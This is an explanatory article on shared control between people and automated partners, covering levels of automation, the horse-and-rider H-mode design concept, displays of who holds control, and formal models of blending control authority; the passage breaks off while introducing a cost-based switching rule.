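# Shared control between a person and an AI partner: horse-mode interaction and displays of who holds control

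## What it means to share control with an automated partner

In shared control, a person and an automated partner act on the same task at the same time. For example, both turn one steering wheel or send commands to one robot arm. Engineers use shared control in cars, powered wheelchairs, drones, surgical tools and video games, usually because the person and the machine are good at different things. Horse-mode, or H-mode, is a version modeled on horse riding, in which the person keeps hold of the reins and gives the automation more or less freedom.

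In a small laboratory game, a player and a software agent steer the same lander while the player also does a memory task, and the result depends on both tasks. The difficulty for the player is working out when the agent needs help and when it can manage alone. Helping all the time is a poor strategy because it takes attention away from the memory task, and never helping is also poor because the agent sometimes needs help.

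### Sharing, trading and supervising

Control authority is how far one partner's input determines what the system does. The term also covers who may change that share. *An Analysis of Human-Robot Information Streams to Inform Dynamic Autonomy Allocation* (2021) describes the whole field of shared control as a search for the best allocation of this authority. A partner can provide plenty of input and have very little authority, as when someone pushes a wheelchair's joystick towards a wall and the software cancels the command.

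In traded control, the partners pass control back and forth, and only one holds it at a time. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes an example. A human co-pilot watches a virtual world through an agent's viewpoint and takes over the avatar when the agent fails badly. The system then suppresses the agent's movement and speech while the co-pilot finishes the task and hands control back.

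That paper calls its set-up "shared autonomy", although the two partners never act together, and usage varies in other papers too. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) counts switching between partners as one kind of shared control, alongside schemes that merge their commands. *Simultaneous Achievement of Driver Assistance and Skill Development* (2019) reserves "shared control" for a single task carried out through a single input, such as a steering wheel, and calls the wider family cooperative control. The narrower usage is practical because it separates two very different situations for the person. In shared control, the person's hand movements normally have some effect at every moment, but in traded control, where the partners take turns, they may have none, and a person who has missed the switch can keep steering after the automation has taken over.

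In supervisory control, the person sets a goal, watches, and steps in when something goes wrong, without working on the task in between. Stepping in usually means taking over control from the automation, so supervisory control is often combined with traded control. The lander player's control might be shared, traded or supervisory, depending on whether the game adds the two partners' thrusts together, switches between them, or leaves the player to watch until a rescue is needed.

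### Levels of automation

The older way to describe how a person and a computer divide control is a scale. Sheridan and Verplank proposed the best-known one in 1978. It has ten levels, which *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sets out in a table. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

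Critics cited in *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies review by a committee of US researchers, call such scales unscientific and say they treat people and machines as interchangeable. Kaber and Endsley, who defend the scales, reply that the levels give the vague word "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning, and that a system can change level during a task. Gao and colleagues report an objection from Shneiderman that seems harder to answer. He objects that on a single scale from manual to automatic, more automation must mean less human control. He puts automation and human control on separate axes, so a system can have a lot of both.

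The ten levels are also hard to apply to shared control. They describe decisions, in which someone can propose, approve or veto an option, and steering involves few of these. When a driver and a motor both turn the wheel, neither proposes anything, and the two forces together determine where the car goes.

More recent scales are more detailed but still have this problem. In *Designing by Degree*, van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) name eight levels and state whether the person at each is in the loop (engaged in every step), on the loop (monitoring and able to intervene) or out of the loop. They built interfaces for a fleet of uncrewed naval boats at two of these levels, and two naval experts found that each suited different situations. Two more experts then tried a mixed design. The evaluations supported using different levels for gathering information, interpreting it, deciding and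 acting. Four people are thin evidence, but even without them it is plausible that a machine can have a great deal of authority over one part of a job and almost none over the next.

### Four questions for any scheme

Instead of asking how automated a system is, one can ask how it settles four things:

1. Who acts on the task?
2. Whose input prevails when the partners conflict?
3. Who may change the split?
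4. How does each partner learn that it has changed?

*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Cimolino and Graham, 2022) is the most systematic comparison of shared-control systems. It places 55 systems from six fields on four axes, together called a dimension space.

Their AI Role axis covers who does what. A supportive AI helps with the person's tasks while the person stays mainly in control. A delegated role lets the person hand tasks over, a cooptable role lets the person take over tasks that the AI is performing, and a reciprocal role allows both. A complementary AI has tasks that the person never performs. The Supervision axis records which partner, if either, corrects the other's mistakes. The Influence axis records whether each partner's commands respond to the other's. Mediation, the simplest axis, records whether the system combines the two commands or selects one of them. By a count of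 their table, 42 systems combine commands and 13 select one, so their use of "shared control" includes a good deal of what is strictly traded control.

| System | AI role | Who corrects whom | Who responds to whom | Commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power wheelchair that avoids obstacles | Supportive | AI corrects the user | AI responds to the user | Combined |
| Tesla's Navigate on Autopilot | Delegated | Driver corrects the AI | Neither | Selected |
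| H-mode car | Cooptable | Driver corrects the AI | Each to the other | Combined |
| Micron, a surgical tool that filters tremor | Supportive | Neither | Each to the other | Combined |
| *Zac - O Esquilo*, a one-button game | Complementary | Neither | Neither | Combined |

The differences follow from what designers assume about the person. All nine mobility devices in the survey make the AI the supervisor because the designers expect the user to make steering errors. One wheelchair averages the user's command with a path planner's. Another builds a model of the user and picks the command it predicts the user will find most agreeable. It is mostly unknown whether users do find it agreeable, since many of the evaluations included no disabled people.

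Surgical robots start from the opposite assumption, that the person has the better judgement. Micron removes only the high-frequency part of the surgeon's hand movement, to cancel tremor, and passes on the rest. None of the surgical systems selects one partner's command and discards the other's. Cars divide control in more varied ways. With some lane-keeping assistants, the driver can overrule a correction by pushing harder on the wheel, whereas Navigate on Autopilot does all the highway driving until the driver takes over. In *Zac - O Esquilo*, a version of *Frogger* for players with motor disabilities, the player decides when to jump and the software decides in which direction, so there is little chance of conflict between them.

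A person's commands can be subject to limits even when they always override the automation's. In *A human-in-the-loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (2026), the operator of a two-armed robot squeezes a grip button to replace the blended command with their own, but the robot still enforces its limits on workspace, speed and force.

In every system Cimolino and Graham surveyed, only the human allocates the tasks. Yet several of these systems override the person from moment to moment, a pattern Cimolino and Graham call the vigilant savior. A wheelchair user can decide where to go and still have the system override how they steer over the next half-metre. A scheme can therefore give authority over the task to one partner and authority over the next command to the other.

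The axes of the dimension space were derived from the same 55 systems that were then classified along them, partly by informal judgement. Their neat fit therefore doesn't show that they would suit a new system equally well.

The National Academies distinguish adaptable automation, where the person sets the level of automation, from adaptive automation, where the system does. One adaptive system, from the US Air Force, takes control of a fighter when it detects that the plane is about to hit the ground. It has saved several lives, though it may also make pilots complacent. The few studies that compare the two approaches generally favour adaptable automation on workload, performance and user preference. But with adaptable automation the person, like the lander player, may be too busy to change the setting when it needs changing.

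Some arrangements fall in between. *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (2022) describes an earlier scheme in which either partner can propose a trade of control, but the other must consent.

### Three signals that are easy to confuse

None of the four axes covers how a partner finds out that the split of control has changed. Influence comes closest, but a partner can feel what the other is doing without knowing who is in charge. At least three kinds of signal are used to indicate a change.

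A *control-state display* shows who has control now, or how much each party has. *Perceived Agency During Agent-Avatar Control Transitions in Virtual Reality* (2026) describes a simple example. An experimenter moves a virtual human and can switch it to pre-recorded motion, and a line of text on the experimenter's side changes from "System Ready" to "Takeover in progress..." and then "Takeover Start". The participant talking to the virtual human also has a panel, but it lists interview questions, so this kind of display can inform one party about control without informing the other.

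A *control-granting indicator* shows that control is being offered, or that a partner has requested or received it. The consent scheme just described needs one because people can't agree to a proposal they haven't noticed. The visible veto countdown that van Tuijn and colleagues propose for their boats serves a similar purpose, showing the operator that a decision is still theirs for a few more seconds.

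A *partner-input display* shows what the other partner is commanding but not who holds authority. The usual example is haptic shared control, in which both partners apply force to one wheel or stick and, according to *Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms* (2020), continuously monitor each other through touch. When the wheel tugs to the left, the driver can feel which way the automation is steering but not whether it will give way to a push to the right.

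In the lander game, the display could include a label reading "agent flying", a message that the agent needs help, and an arrow showing the agent's current thrust. The arrow helps the player judge the agent's flying, the message signals when to look, and the label only keeps the player from being mistaken about who is flying. If an experiment adds all three at once and landings improve, it can't show which of them caused the improvement.

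### Knowing the mode and staying in the loop

Mode awareness is the person's correct knowledge of what the automation is doing and what is left to them. Without it, the person experiences mode confusion, which van Tuijn and colleagues list as a drawback of their own mixed design because an operator may misunderstand who is in control. They propose making the current mode explicit, which they say prevents surprises. This is a rationale for a design they still label a concept, and whether such displays work has to be tested. Cimolino and Graham note that players can also become confused about what the AI is doing when a game automates some of their inputs.

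The out-of-the-loop problem is broader than mode confusion. People who monitor automation tend to lose track of the situation itself and then perform badly when they have to act. The National Academies give several causes, including lapses of vigilance, misplaced trust, poor feedback from the system, and lower engagement from having less to do. A driver can know that the car is steering itself, which is good mode awareness, but not know that a lorry is braking ahead. A control-state display might prevent mode confusion without helping the driver notice the lorry. The committee also says that transparency in general helps only after the person's attention has turned to the system.

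Better automation does not remove the difficulty and may make it worse. Researchers have found that more automation improves results when all is well but makes failures worse, because people have come to depend on it. They call this the lumberjack effect. Endsley's "automation conundrum" is a similar problem with reliability, in which the more reliable the automation is, the less likely the person overseeing it is to be ready to take over. Other work draws that person's attention away further, and automation is often meant to free people for other work.

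Taking over from automation therefore has its own drawbacks. *Pilot Performance, Workload, and Situation Awareness During Lunar Landing Mode Transitions* tested 13 people in a simulator of NASA's planned Altair lander, switching them from full autopilot to manual modes. In half the approaches, the landing point also changed at the moment of the switch. The paper defines a "graceful" transition as one with no unsafe drop in flying performance and no unacceptable change in workload or in the pilot's grasp of the situation.

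### Why more handover is not the aim

Sometimes it is clearly right to hand over a lot of control. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024), eight people flying a simulated lander without help reached the goal 14% of the time. With one form of assistance, the crash rate was only 3.6%, but the player had less autonomy. Participants answered one question about how much they felt in control and another about how much they believed their inputs affected the craft's path. The second question was needed because a person can have full authority over a lander and still feel it is out of control.

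PsyPost's *brain controlled assistive robots work best when they share the workload* reports a test of an assistive robot in which full automation was the fastest and easiest option but succeeded at 66.7% of tasks, compared with 80% for shared autonomy. This is a news account of a single study, so the exact gap deserves little weight. However, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, summarised by Gao and colleagues, found that on average people working with AI did not outperform the better of the two working alone.

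The share of landings a player hands over does not determine how well the pair performs. Suppose an agent lands successfully 90% of the time on smooth ground and 40% on rough, a player manages 60% on either, and half the landings are of each kind. Alone, the agent succeeds 65% of the time and the player 60%. If the player takes over only on rough ground, the pair succeeds 75% of the time. If the player takes over only on smooth ground, the pair succeeds 50% of the time, even though the player still hands over half the landings. The gain comes from giving control to whoever would do better in each situation, so if the agent were better everywhere, the player would gain nothing by taking over. If the player also has a memory task to do, they should leave the agent some landings they would fly slightly better themselves, because their attention is more useful on the memory task.

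Matching of this kind depends on predicting the agent's failures. *Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, 2023), which also used a lunar lander game, starts from the premise that a person who can't predict when an AI will malfunction can't intervene in time.

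## The horse-and-rider design argument and studies of real riders

Riders can't fully predict a horse, and they learn much of what it is about to do through their hands and seat. Flemisch, Adams and colleagues (2003) proposed in the NASA memorandum *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction* that people should be able to drive and fly automated vehicles the way they ride horses. They called this comparison the H-metaphor and the resulting way of interacting with a vehicle H-mode.

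Flemisch and colleagues' main example of what to avoid was the airliner of the late twentieth century. It could fly most of a route without manual control, which left the pilots supervising. On some aircraft the stick had become a sprung device, so pilots felt only their own inputs through it. Manufacturers had added new functions one box at a time, and some functions took precedence over others in ways that surprised the crew. Airlines kept this reasonably safe with intensive, repeated training, and Flemisch and colleagues advised against giving the same kind of automation to people without that training.

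### What a design metaphor is for

Designers know how they mean a system to work, but users see only the system itself, with its controls, labels and instructions. If these are confusing, users misunderstand how it works. A metaphor helps by letting them apply what they already know. The desktop metaphor, which Xerox defined and Apple refined, let people who knew real desks guess how to handle electronic documents.

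Flemisch and colleagues borrow only some of the horse's traits. They say they want a vehicle that can move safely through its surroundings by itself, communicates with the person continuously through touch, and takes account of how engaged the person is. They don't want a replica of a horse, a temperamental vehicle, or one that routinely runs without a person. They also note that horses need vigilance and that riding takes substantial training.

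### One ride, on a tight and a loose rein

The horse-and-rider argument compares a cyclist with someone on a horse. The cyclist is late for an appointment and crossing an unfamiliar, crowded park, and has to keep stopping because they can't steer and read a map at once. A rider can let the reins out and read the map because the horse avoids trees and people by instinct. The rider can still feel what the horse is doing through the reins and the saddle.

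If the way ahead becomes unclear, the horse slows down, looks for a path without obstacles and tries to get the rider involved again. The rider can then shorten the reins and choose the route. If danger appears suddenly, the horse reacts without waiting for the rider. A vehicle built on this model would drive more cautiously when uncertain, and the driver would feel its intended direction through the stick. If the driver were incapacitated, the vehicle would bring itself to a safe state, for example by stopping.

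On a tight rein, the rider directs the horse closely, as in dressage. On a loose rein, the horse has more autonomy while the rider does something else, such as roping cattle, but the rider still has physical contact and can make small corrections. In the vehicle, a driver might go from loose to tight rein by gripping the stick firmly.

Flemisch and colleagues left open whether the two settings should be separate modes or the ends of a continuum, and whether there should be a midpoint at which both partners contribute equally or a seesaw effect that tips control to one side. A display could announce a definite moment of change between two modes, but on a continuum each partner's share of control would drift up and down, so a label reading "automation in control" would be wrong or vague much of the time.

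An appendix compares the horse with existing vehicles. These are some of its entries, slightly reworded:

| | Car without cruise control | Late twentieth-century airliner | Horse or H-mode vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | Mainly one-way | Mainly one-way, partly two-way | Mainly two-way |
| Importance of vision for guidance | High | High | Medium |
| Redundancy of signals | Low | Medium | High |
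| Negotiation between different wills | None | Hidden, brittle, either/or | Open and fluid |
| Who is in the physical loop | The person | One or the other, for each axis | Both at once |

The row on wills reflects a requirement that Flemisch and colleagues call transparency of will. When there is good reason for the vehicle to depart from what the person wants, the person should intuitively understand how serious the situation is and what the vehicle's proposed response is.

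### The aircraft version

In 2006, Goodrich, Flemisch and colleagues turned the horse-and-rider metaphor into a concept for aircraft in *Application of the H-Mode, a Design and Interaction Concept*. The pilot and the automation both issue commands through a side-stick and a speed lever that can push back. A lower layer of software keeps the aircraft stable. The automation deals only with the near future, and a separate system does the long-range planning. This deliberate limit gives the pilot something physical to do throughout the flight and keeps the messages between the partners simple.

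In tight reins, the pilot flies and the automation normally sends nothing to the stick. If it detects a conflict, such as an obstacle ahead, it alerts the pilot through the displays and the stick. Above a set level of severity, it also applies a force that will steer the aircraft away if the pilot does nothing. The pilot can avoid the conflict in a different way, or push back against the force and carry on. Once the pilot has shown a clear and informed intention to continue, the automation may reduce or stop its resistance. In Goodrich and colleagues' view, the pilot keeps authority because this force is limited in strength or duration.

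In loose reins, the automation carries out a defined task, such as following a route or landing. A pilot who touches the stick lightly can feel the automation's commands. Light pressure adjusts the task. For example, pushing on the speed lever changes the distance to the aircraft in front, and a small force on the stick during landing moves the aim point. The controls feel heavier as the adjustment nears a limit. A sustained firm input puts the aircraft back in tight reins.

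The automation can be set to wait for the pilot's input at important points in the flight. At decision height, for example, the pilot must confirm that it is safe to land, or the aircraft breaks off the approach. This protects against an incapacitated pilot, the equivalent of the incapacitated rider, and also against a pilot who is well but not paying attention.

The pilot decides whether to land, whether to accept a manoeuvre the automation offers, and whether to continue towards a hazard. But if the pilot has too little time to react, the automation takes a cautious action by itself. If the automation becomes more uncertain and signals the pilot to take over, the pilot can't always decline.

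H-mode was a proposal at this stage. NASA had built several simulator prototypes, but a study was still being planned to compare H-mode with manual control and conventional automation on performance, workload and situation awareness.

### Does felt control need a label?

A real horse gives no separate signal to show who is in control. Goodrich and colleagues describe a cart horse that wants to avoid a rut. It turns its head, the driver feels the tension in the reins change, and the driver accepts the move by relaxing the reins or rejects it by tightening them. A "horse steering" sign would give this driver no new information, and the driver would have to look at it, usually while watching something else on a loose rein. Riders who take up the reins themselves would have little use for a sign either, because they already know they have done so.

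This is a good argument against an explicit indicator, but the aircraft concept has several. To enter a holding pattern, in which an aircraft circles a fixed point, the pilot first steadies the aircraft on a marker. The automation highlights the procedure to show that it can take over, which is a control-granting indicator. When the pilot signals "yes", a magenta line shows the path the automation is following, which is close to a partner-input display. At the same moment, the feel of the stick changes to indicate that the aircraft now has control. This is a control-state display, though the pilot feels it instead of reading it.

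An earlier exploratory study at NASA and the German Aerospace Center (DLR) had taken a similar approach. A colleague behind a curtain played the part of the automation, using a second stick linked to the participant's, while the researchers developed a set of touch signals. One was a vibration that combined information about danger with the degree of automation, which a horse does not provide. The people who developed the horse metaphor evidently thought that rein-like feedback needed supplementing, though neither paper tests whether it did.

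One likely reason is that a steady stick is ambiguous. In tight reins, the automation sends no manoeuvring command unless a conflict is imminent, and in loose reins it has little to command on a straight leg. A pilot resting a hand on the stick might feel almost the same thing in both modes, and could believe that the automation was following the route when it was only monitoring for obstacles. The changed feel of the stick would let the pilot tell the two modes apart.

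A rider who lets go of the reins still has contact with the horse through the saddle. Flemisch and colleagues suggest starting with a side-stick, which they compare to driving a cart, where the reins are the main physical link. With only a side-stick, a pilot who needs both hands for something else has no physical link to the aircraft. The lander player from the previous section may never have had such a link, since an ordinary keyboard gives no force feedback.

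Horses also give signals that don't come through the reins. According to the memorandum, ears pointing forward mean interest if the body is relaxed and fear if it is tense. One ear forward and one back means the horse is listening to the rider, and a snort is a warning. A machine has none of these cues unless someone designs them. It also receives less information about its rider than a horse does. Texas A&M University's *Complemation*, a laboratory's programme statement that still uses the horse metaphor, notes that vehicles detect only their riders' overt behaviour. The laboratory proposes sensing brain and body signals to detect lapses of attention earlier, but the page reports no results.

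The case for leaving out an indicator of who holds control seems strongest when the person starts the change and has a hand on a control that pushes back. It is much weaker when the automation starts the change, or when the person can feel nothing through the control.

### A year among horses and trainers

Flemisch and colleagues drew mostly on riding manuals and books about horse behaviour. Eakta Jain, a computer scientist at the University of Florida, instead watched people work with horses. She and Christina Gardner-McCune reported the study in *Horse as Teacher* (2023), which concerns how a working relationship begins. They looked for recurring themes in observations, interviews and journal entries from a year of fieldwork, and derived design guidelines from those themes.

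According to the University of Florida's *How a horse whisperer can help engineers build better robots* (2023), Jain spent months observing classes at the university's Horse Teaching Unit in Gainesville and interviewed thoroughbred trainers and horse owners. She also learned to ride, after finding that watching and talking weren't enough. Flemisch and colleagues had similarly recommended that readers ride a horse, because a table couldn't convey the difference.

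Her most concrete observation is that horses show what they are attending to by pointing their ears at it. She suggests that a robot's "ears" could turn towards a knock at the door, or that a car could show a visual signal on the side where there is a pedestrian. These signals would help someone on a loose rein see what the machine has detected and, when no signal appears, what it may have missed. But they do not show who is in control, since a car can signal that a pedestrian is there and still leave the braking to the driver.

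The other main finding is about respect. In Science News' *How understanding horses could inspire more trustworthy robots*, Jain describes horses showing respect by matching a trainer's pace or leaving a safe distance when walking. Trainers look for these signs in simple handling, when little is at stake, and give the horse more freedom and harder tasks after it has responded well. It is doubtful that a machine can respect anyone, but this procedure doesn't require it to, so a driver could reasonably treat a new car the same way.

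The fieldwork is good evidence of what trainers at one teaching unit do and what a novice rider notices. It did not involve a robot, so the guidelines are suggestions that still need testing.

Other research on riding casts some doubt on the idea that riders simply feel a horse's intentions. *No More Evasion* (2025), a review of equestrian language, criticises labels such as "evasion" and "disobedience" because they blame the horse and overlook several possible motives for what it did. Szczepek Reed and Lundesjö Kvart (2025), in *The Role of Horses as Instructional and Diagnostic Partners in Riding Lessons*, found that riding teachers treat horses as co-teachers. Learners in these lessons have an expert beside them who can interpret the horse's responses. If people need lessons to read a horse and can still misread it afterwards, they are unlikely to understand a force on a control stick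 without explanation.

### From horses to AI in general

*What Human-Horse Interactions may Teach us About Effective Human-AI Interactions* (Jarrahi and Ahalt, 2024) extends the comparison beyond vehicles. Jarrahi and Ahalt argue that AI should complement people, as a horse does, instead of imitating them. They say that trust between horse and rider depends on predictability, but general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT are opaque and inconsistent. As a partial remedy, they suggest making more use of narrower models trained on good data from one field. They also want AI systems to offer warnings and alternatives, while people keep the final authority and most of the responsibility.

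This is an essay with no experiment behind it, and it is more optimistic about partnership than the evidence supports. Jarrahi and Ahalt describe a united human-AI team as superior to either working alone, but the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues did not find this on average. The essay also changes the meaning of the reins, which here symbolise human authority and have as their counterpart a set of guidelines and regulations for AI. A person working with a chatbot can't feel those rules tighten as a rider feels reins, so any change in who is in charge would have to appear on the screen.

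Lum (2023), in *Human-Animal Teaming as a Model for Human-AI-Robot Teaming*, makes a more psychological argument. Most people have much more experience with animals than with robots and are better at recognising an animal's limits. If a robot reminds them of an animal, they may expect less of it, get less frustrated, and trust it about as much as it deserves. Part of her case is that neither animals nor robots can communicate in natural language, which is out of date now that language models can hold a conversation. A machine that talks fluently invites comparison with a person, so people may expect more of it. Most people's familiarity is also with animals in general rather than horses, and many who have lived with a dog have never used reins.

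### Where a machine is unlike a horse

Riding works partly because both partners have trained for it. Trainers expose a young horse to strange things, such as a flapping sack, until it stops shying at them. They teach it cues by applying pressure and releasing it when the horse responds. Flemisch and colleagues treat this training more as a guide to developing and testing a vehicle in stages than as a guide to operating one. But a change in rein tension means something because horse and rider have both learned its meaning. Someone picking up a hire car hasn't learned what a tug on the wheel means, and a software update could change that meaning overnight.

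The horse is also in danger, so it avoids a tree for its own sake, and the rider benefits because hitting the tree would hurt both of them. A low branch may threaten only the rider, since the horse can pass under it. Flemisch and colleagues want the vehicle to weigh threats to its own well-being, and "presumably" to that of its occupants, against what the user wants. For a machine, "presumably" isn't enough, because it has nothing at stake and designers have to specify whom it protects. This is partly an advantage, since they can design it to avoid hazards that threaten only the occupants.

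A horse's will to survive can also lead it to disregard its rider. Horses judge where a rider ranks in their social hierarchy, and if the rider seems uncertain, the horse may act on its own judgment, particularly when the risk is high. In the aircraft concept, by contrast, the automation gives way to a determined pilot. It is sensible to leave out the horse's self-interest, but that self-interest also makes the horse cautious, so engineers have to build in caution separately.

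Slowing down when unsure is probably the hardest part of the horse's behavior to build, and it is what makes it safe to read a map on horseback. A machine can do this only if it can detect its own uncertainty. Goodrich and colleagues give the example of distinguishing an empty bag on the road from a chunk of concrete, a problem they considered far from solvable in general in 2006. A horse that is puzzled by a bag hesitates or shies, and the rider feels it. A vision system might classify the concrete as a bag with high confidence and drive straight on, and the driver would feel nothing unusual through the wheel. A label reading "automation driving" would still be correct, so it wouldn't alert the driver to the mistake either.

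Thinking about horses can help designers remove some machine failures. Goodrich and colleagues cite the crash of American Airlines flight 965 near Cali, Colombia, whose crew had mistakenly entered a waypoint unrelated to their route. A rider can't give a horse a destination as a string of letters, and in H-mode the pilot similarly points the aircraft at a place instead of typing a code for it. This should make this kind of error less likely.

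### What the analogy can prove

Riders have long shared control with horses, which have their own perception and aims. They do this mostly by touch, keeping general command while attending to other things. Riding shows that such an arrangement is possible, at least for trained people and trained animals. The comparison is also a good source of ideas, and several of them, such as waiting for the pilot's consent before landing, make sense even without it.

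The horse metaphor can't show which of two designs is better, because it supports too many of them. Goodrich and colleagues let a determined pilot continue towards a hazard, while Science News' account of the Florida work gives the example of a self-driving car that stops to avoid hitting something even when a person orders it forward. A good horse might plausibly do either. Flemisch and colleagues regard the metaphor's flexibility as a strength, since designers can drop whatever doesn't suit a vehicle, but that flexibility also means a failed design need never count as evidence against the metaphor.

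The claim about indicators is easier to test. If people can tell who is flying from the feel of the controls alone, adding a label that shows who has control to a stick that already pushes back should not change when they take over or how often they are wrong about who is flying. If they can't, the label should help most when the automation has started the change of control or the stick is still.

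## Formal models of dividing control authority

An engineer building a shared-control system needs an explicit rule for how much each partner's input counts, whereas a rider can shorten the reins by feel. The rule also makes clear what a person would need to know to predict the effect of their actions, which helps in judging what useful information an indicator of control could add.

### Blending two commands

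Input blending takes a weighted average of the two partners' commands:

u = (1 − α)h + αa

Here h is the person's command, a is the automation's, and u is the command that reaches the motors. The weight α is the automation's share of authority, from 0 (the person has full control) to 1 (the automation does). *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) describes linear blending as the de facto standard in shared-control planning, widely used in assistive wheelchairs. In *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020), α is the operator's share instead.

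Suppose the person steers 10° left and the automation 2° right. At α = 0.3, the result is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 6.4° left. At α = 0.8, it is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 2 = 0.4° left, so the vehicle goes almost straight. To get 6.4° at α = 0.8, the person would have to steer 40° left. Someone who doesn't know α therefore can't predict how their own steering will affect the vehicle.

Watching the result helps only partly, because the person knows h and can see u but doesn't know α or a. A result of 0.4° left could come from an automation that has 80% of the authority and steers 2° right, or from one that has 50% and steers 9.2° right. A control-state display showing α would distinguish the two cases. A partner-input display showing a would also do so if the person had time to calculate α. But when both partners command the same angle, u is the same for every α, so neither the result nor the partner's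 input reveals the split.

Choosing α is usually the hard part, according to *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (2022), because the right value depends on the task, the user's skill, intention and preferences, and how uncertain the robot is. *BlenDAgger* (2026) describes a system in which a person corrects a robot's learned behaviour while it works. The person gets more control when their command points in a different direction from the robot's, when the robot is uncertain, or when they push the input device further. The system changes α gradually so that the person can react to the shift, which means there is no single moment at which a label could mark a change of control.

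Averaging the partners' inputs works badly when they disagree about direction. If a robot is heading for a tree and the person steers left while the automation steers equally far right, equal weights send it into the tree. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* warns that a blended action may be worse than either partner's own, and airliners that sum two pilots' sidestick inputs face a related problem. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) attributes mode confusion to such disagreement, on the grounds that a pilot who agrees with what the autopilot is doing isn't confused. That seems too strong, since a driver and a car may both be holding a straight course while the driver wrongly believes that the car will steer round the next bend. The driver is already confused about the mode, although nothing goes wrong until the bend.

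### Sharing one steering wheel

In haptic shared control, the automation acts like a spring that pulls the wheel towards its target angle:

τ = K(t − θ)

The torque τ is the turning force, in newton-metres (Nm). K is the stiffness of the spring, t is the automation's target angle, and θ is the wheel's actual angle. If K is 0.2 Nm per degree and the wheel is 8° from the target, the person feels a torque of 1.6 Nm.

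Izadi and Ghasemi (2020), in *Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms*, add a damping term, which depends on how fast the angles are changing. They model the driver's arms in much the same way, as a spring that pulls the wheel towards the angle the driver intends. Call that angle d and the stiffness of the arms G. If the road exerts no force, the wheel settles where the two pulls balance:

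θ = (Gd + Kt) / (G + K)

This is the blending formula again, with α = K / (G + K), but drivers can now change α by tensing their arms. In the earlier case, the driver intends 10° left and the automation 2° right. If both stiffnesses are 0.2 Nm per degree, the wheel settles at 4° left. If the driver tenses their arms enough to raise their stiffness to 0.4 Nm per degree, it settles at 6° left. The wheel is then 8° from the automation's target, so the driver is holding it against the 1.6 Nm just calculated.

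The driver can't tell from the force alone how much authority the automation has. A pull of 1.6 Nm could come from a stiffness of 0.2 Nm per degree and a gap of 8°, or from a stiffness of 0.8 Nm per degree and a gap of 2°. The driver can find out by turning the wheel one degree further, which adds 0.2 Nm in the first case and 0.8 Nm in the second, but this requires a deliberate test and the ability to feel small changes in force. When the wheel is already at the target, the driver feels no force, however stiff the automation is. This is the steady-stick problem from the aircraft version of horse-mode.

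A driver can also feel forces on a steering wheel without having any authority over it. *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025) describes a system that teaches racing skills through a motorised wheel, with graded levels of assistance. At the highest level, the motor adds a torque that ideally cancels the driver's own, which gives the automation full authority. The learner can feel the wheel turn through a corner but can't change how it turns. As the assistance decreases, the learner takes over the steering.

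### Automation that changes its own stiffness

Two equally stiff partners who disagree can cancel each other out if their stiffness is fixed. Izadi and Ghasemi simulated a driver and an automation that both detect an obstacle but steer toward opposite sides of it. The wheel hardly moved, so on a real road the car would have hit the obstacle. Their adaptive controller deals with this by changing the automation's stiffness and damping as it interacts with the driver.

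In their simulations, the stiffness fades unless a control signal Γ keeps it up:

rate of change of K = bΓ − K

The constant b sets how strongly the signal acts. With no signal, K falls to about 37% of its value in one second. The controller works in steps of a hundredth of a second. At each step it predicts the next ten and chooses the signals for stiffness and damping that give the lowest total cost. In simplified form, the cost at each instant is

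w₁ × |d − θ| + w₂ × |t − θ| + w₃ × |s|

The first term is the gap between the driver's intended angle and the actual one, and the second is the same gap for the automation. In the third, s is the torque measured between the steering wheel and the steering column, which serves as the measure of disagreement. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ depend on the mode:

| Mode | w₁ (driver's intention) | w₂ (automation's target) | w₃ (disagreement) | Result |
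|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Autopilot" | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | Automation loosens and the driver steers |
| "Active safety" | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | Automation stiffens and pulls towards its target |

Despite its name, "autopilot" mode has the automation yield to the driver. Izadi and Ghasemi used it when the simulated driver's arms were stiff enough to steer around the obstacle without help, and the wheel then followed the driver. They used "active safety" mode when the arms were too slack to do this. The wheel then moved closer to the automation's target, and the conflict between driver and automation increased.

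None of the three terms measures the distance to the obstacle. In active safety, the controller pulls towards t, so the car is only as safe as the automation's choice of t. If that choice is wrong, extra stiffness makes the car less safe.

The choice of mode also depends on the stiffness of the driver's arms, which the simulation treats as known. Izadi and Ghasemi say that a real car would have to estimate it as it changes. Even a perfect estimate might mislead, because a slack grip can mean a drowsy driver or a relaxed one on an easy road, and a startled driver who clenches the wheel may look like one with a firm plan. The simulated driver also kept the same intended path throughout, whereas a real driver who felt the wheel stiffen might push back or give up.

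### When a switch is worth its cost

In traded control, α is always 0 or 1, and a rule determines when it switches. In one condition of a driving-simulator study, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), the automation's authority dropped to zero when the driver applied more than 0.2 Nm of torque. Once the driver's torque had stayed below that level for more than a second, the automation gradually took over again. A driver could therefore hand over control unintentionally by relaxing.

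A more general rule is to switch when the expected gain exceeds the cost of switching. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026) work out this rule in *Flip-Team* for a person and an automation with the same goal. Let D be the expected future cost with the automation in control minus the expected future cost with the person in control. Switching has a cost s for the person, for example in attention, and a cost r for the automation.

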